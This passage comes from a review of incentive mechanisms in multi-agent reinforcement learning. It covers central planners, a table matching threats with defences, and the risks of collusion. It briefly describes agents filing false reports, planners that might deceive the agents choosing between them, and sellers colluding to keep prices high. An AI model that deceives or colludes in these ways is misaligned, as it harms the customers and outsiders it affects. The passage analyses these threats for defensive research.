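A central planner removes the need for agents to judge each other. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) introduces one that raises the players' combined reward by calculating how each payment will change their next updates, as a LIO giver does.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) follows such a planner over 4,000 episodes of a Prisoner's Dilemma. At first the planner rewarded the players for cooperating. Once they cooperated reliably, it stopped rewarding mutual cooperation and relied on penalties for defection, which it seldom had to impose. Without the planner, the players did not reach mutual cooperation in any of the three games tested.

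Baumann and colleagues then switched the planner off for another 4,000 episodes. Cooperation lasted in some games but not in others. One would expect it to last in games like Stag Hunt, where neither player gains by being the only one to defect, and to fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also found that even where the planner had to stay on, the incentives required shrank over time.

A planner can protect a worker from a stingy partner by rewarding the worker directly, but this makes every agent vulnerable to the planner. If the planner's objective were to raise one player's reward or lower the total, the same calculation would steer the players toward that outcome. Chelărescu objects that players cannot refuse the planner's rewards and may not be able to inspect the predictions behind them. He considers letting several planners compete, but warns that they might deceive the agents that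 choose between them.

### Which threats remain?

The table matches each threat with the most relevant defence. Some entries rest on experiments and others only on reasoning.

| Threat | Defence | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner defects | Risk capital or reciprocity | A way to tell whether the partner cooperated | Tests in small games |
| A partner stops paying | Binding contract | Enforcement and terms a program can check | Proof, and tests of contracts in general |
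| A partner demands most of the gain | Reciprocity or envy | Willingness to give up some deals | Tests of reciprocity only |
| Payoffs change | DRIVE | Honest reports and the same change for everyone | Tests in small games |
| A member does nothing | Spare capacity | More agents than the task needs | One simulated game |
| Agents file false reports | Reliability score | A checker that liars cannot fool | Simulations with language models |
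| An outsider promises payments | Binding agreement among the players | Enforcement | Reasoning only |
| A member sends fake rewards | None tested | | |
| A rival pays others to stay away | None tested | | |

The evidence on reciprocity comes from games without payments. Piche and colleagues' fixed Advantage Alignment model withstood a learner trained against it, which is a fair test of how well it resists pressure applied through ordinary moves. The test does not show how the model would respond to a partner that pays well at first and then cuts its offers.

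Some of these defences could also make collusion worse. Sellers that punish a defecting partner are better able to keep prices high, because they treat undercutting as defection. A contract that maximises its signers' reward may do so at the expense of customers who have no veto. In tests, reports of harm and instructions to the helper both reduced harmful favours, but these measures have to come from someone who represents the outsiders.

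Fake rewards and payments to stay away are harder to defend against because they raise the recipient's reward. ARCTIC would add each payment to its risk capital and take greater risks. An envious agent would not object to payments that left it ahead of the giver, and a reciprocal agent would treat a generous attacker as a good partner. The reject-reward action lets an agent refuse a reward, but it ended cooperation in its only test.

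An agent could judge its partners by environment reward alone, ignoring incentives. It would then notice that gifts had kept it away from the apples. But by that measure the worker at the lever loses 1 on every trip, however well its partner pays, so the same rule would make it refuse legitimate paid work. To tell the two cases apart, an agent would need to know whether a payment is worth anything outside its own training.
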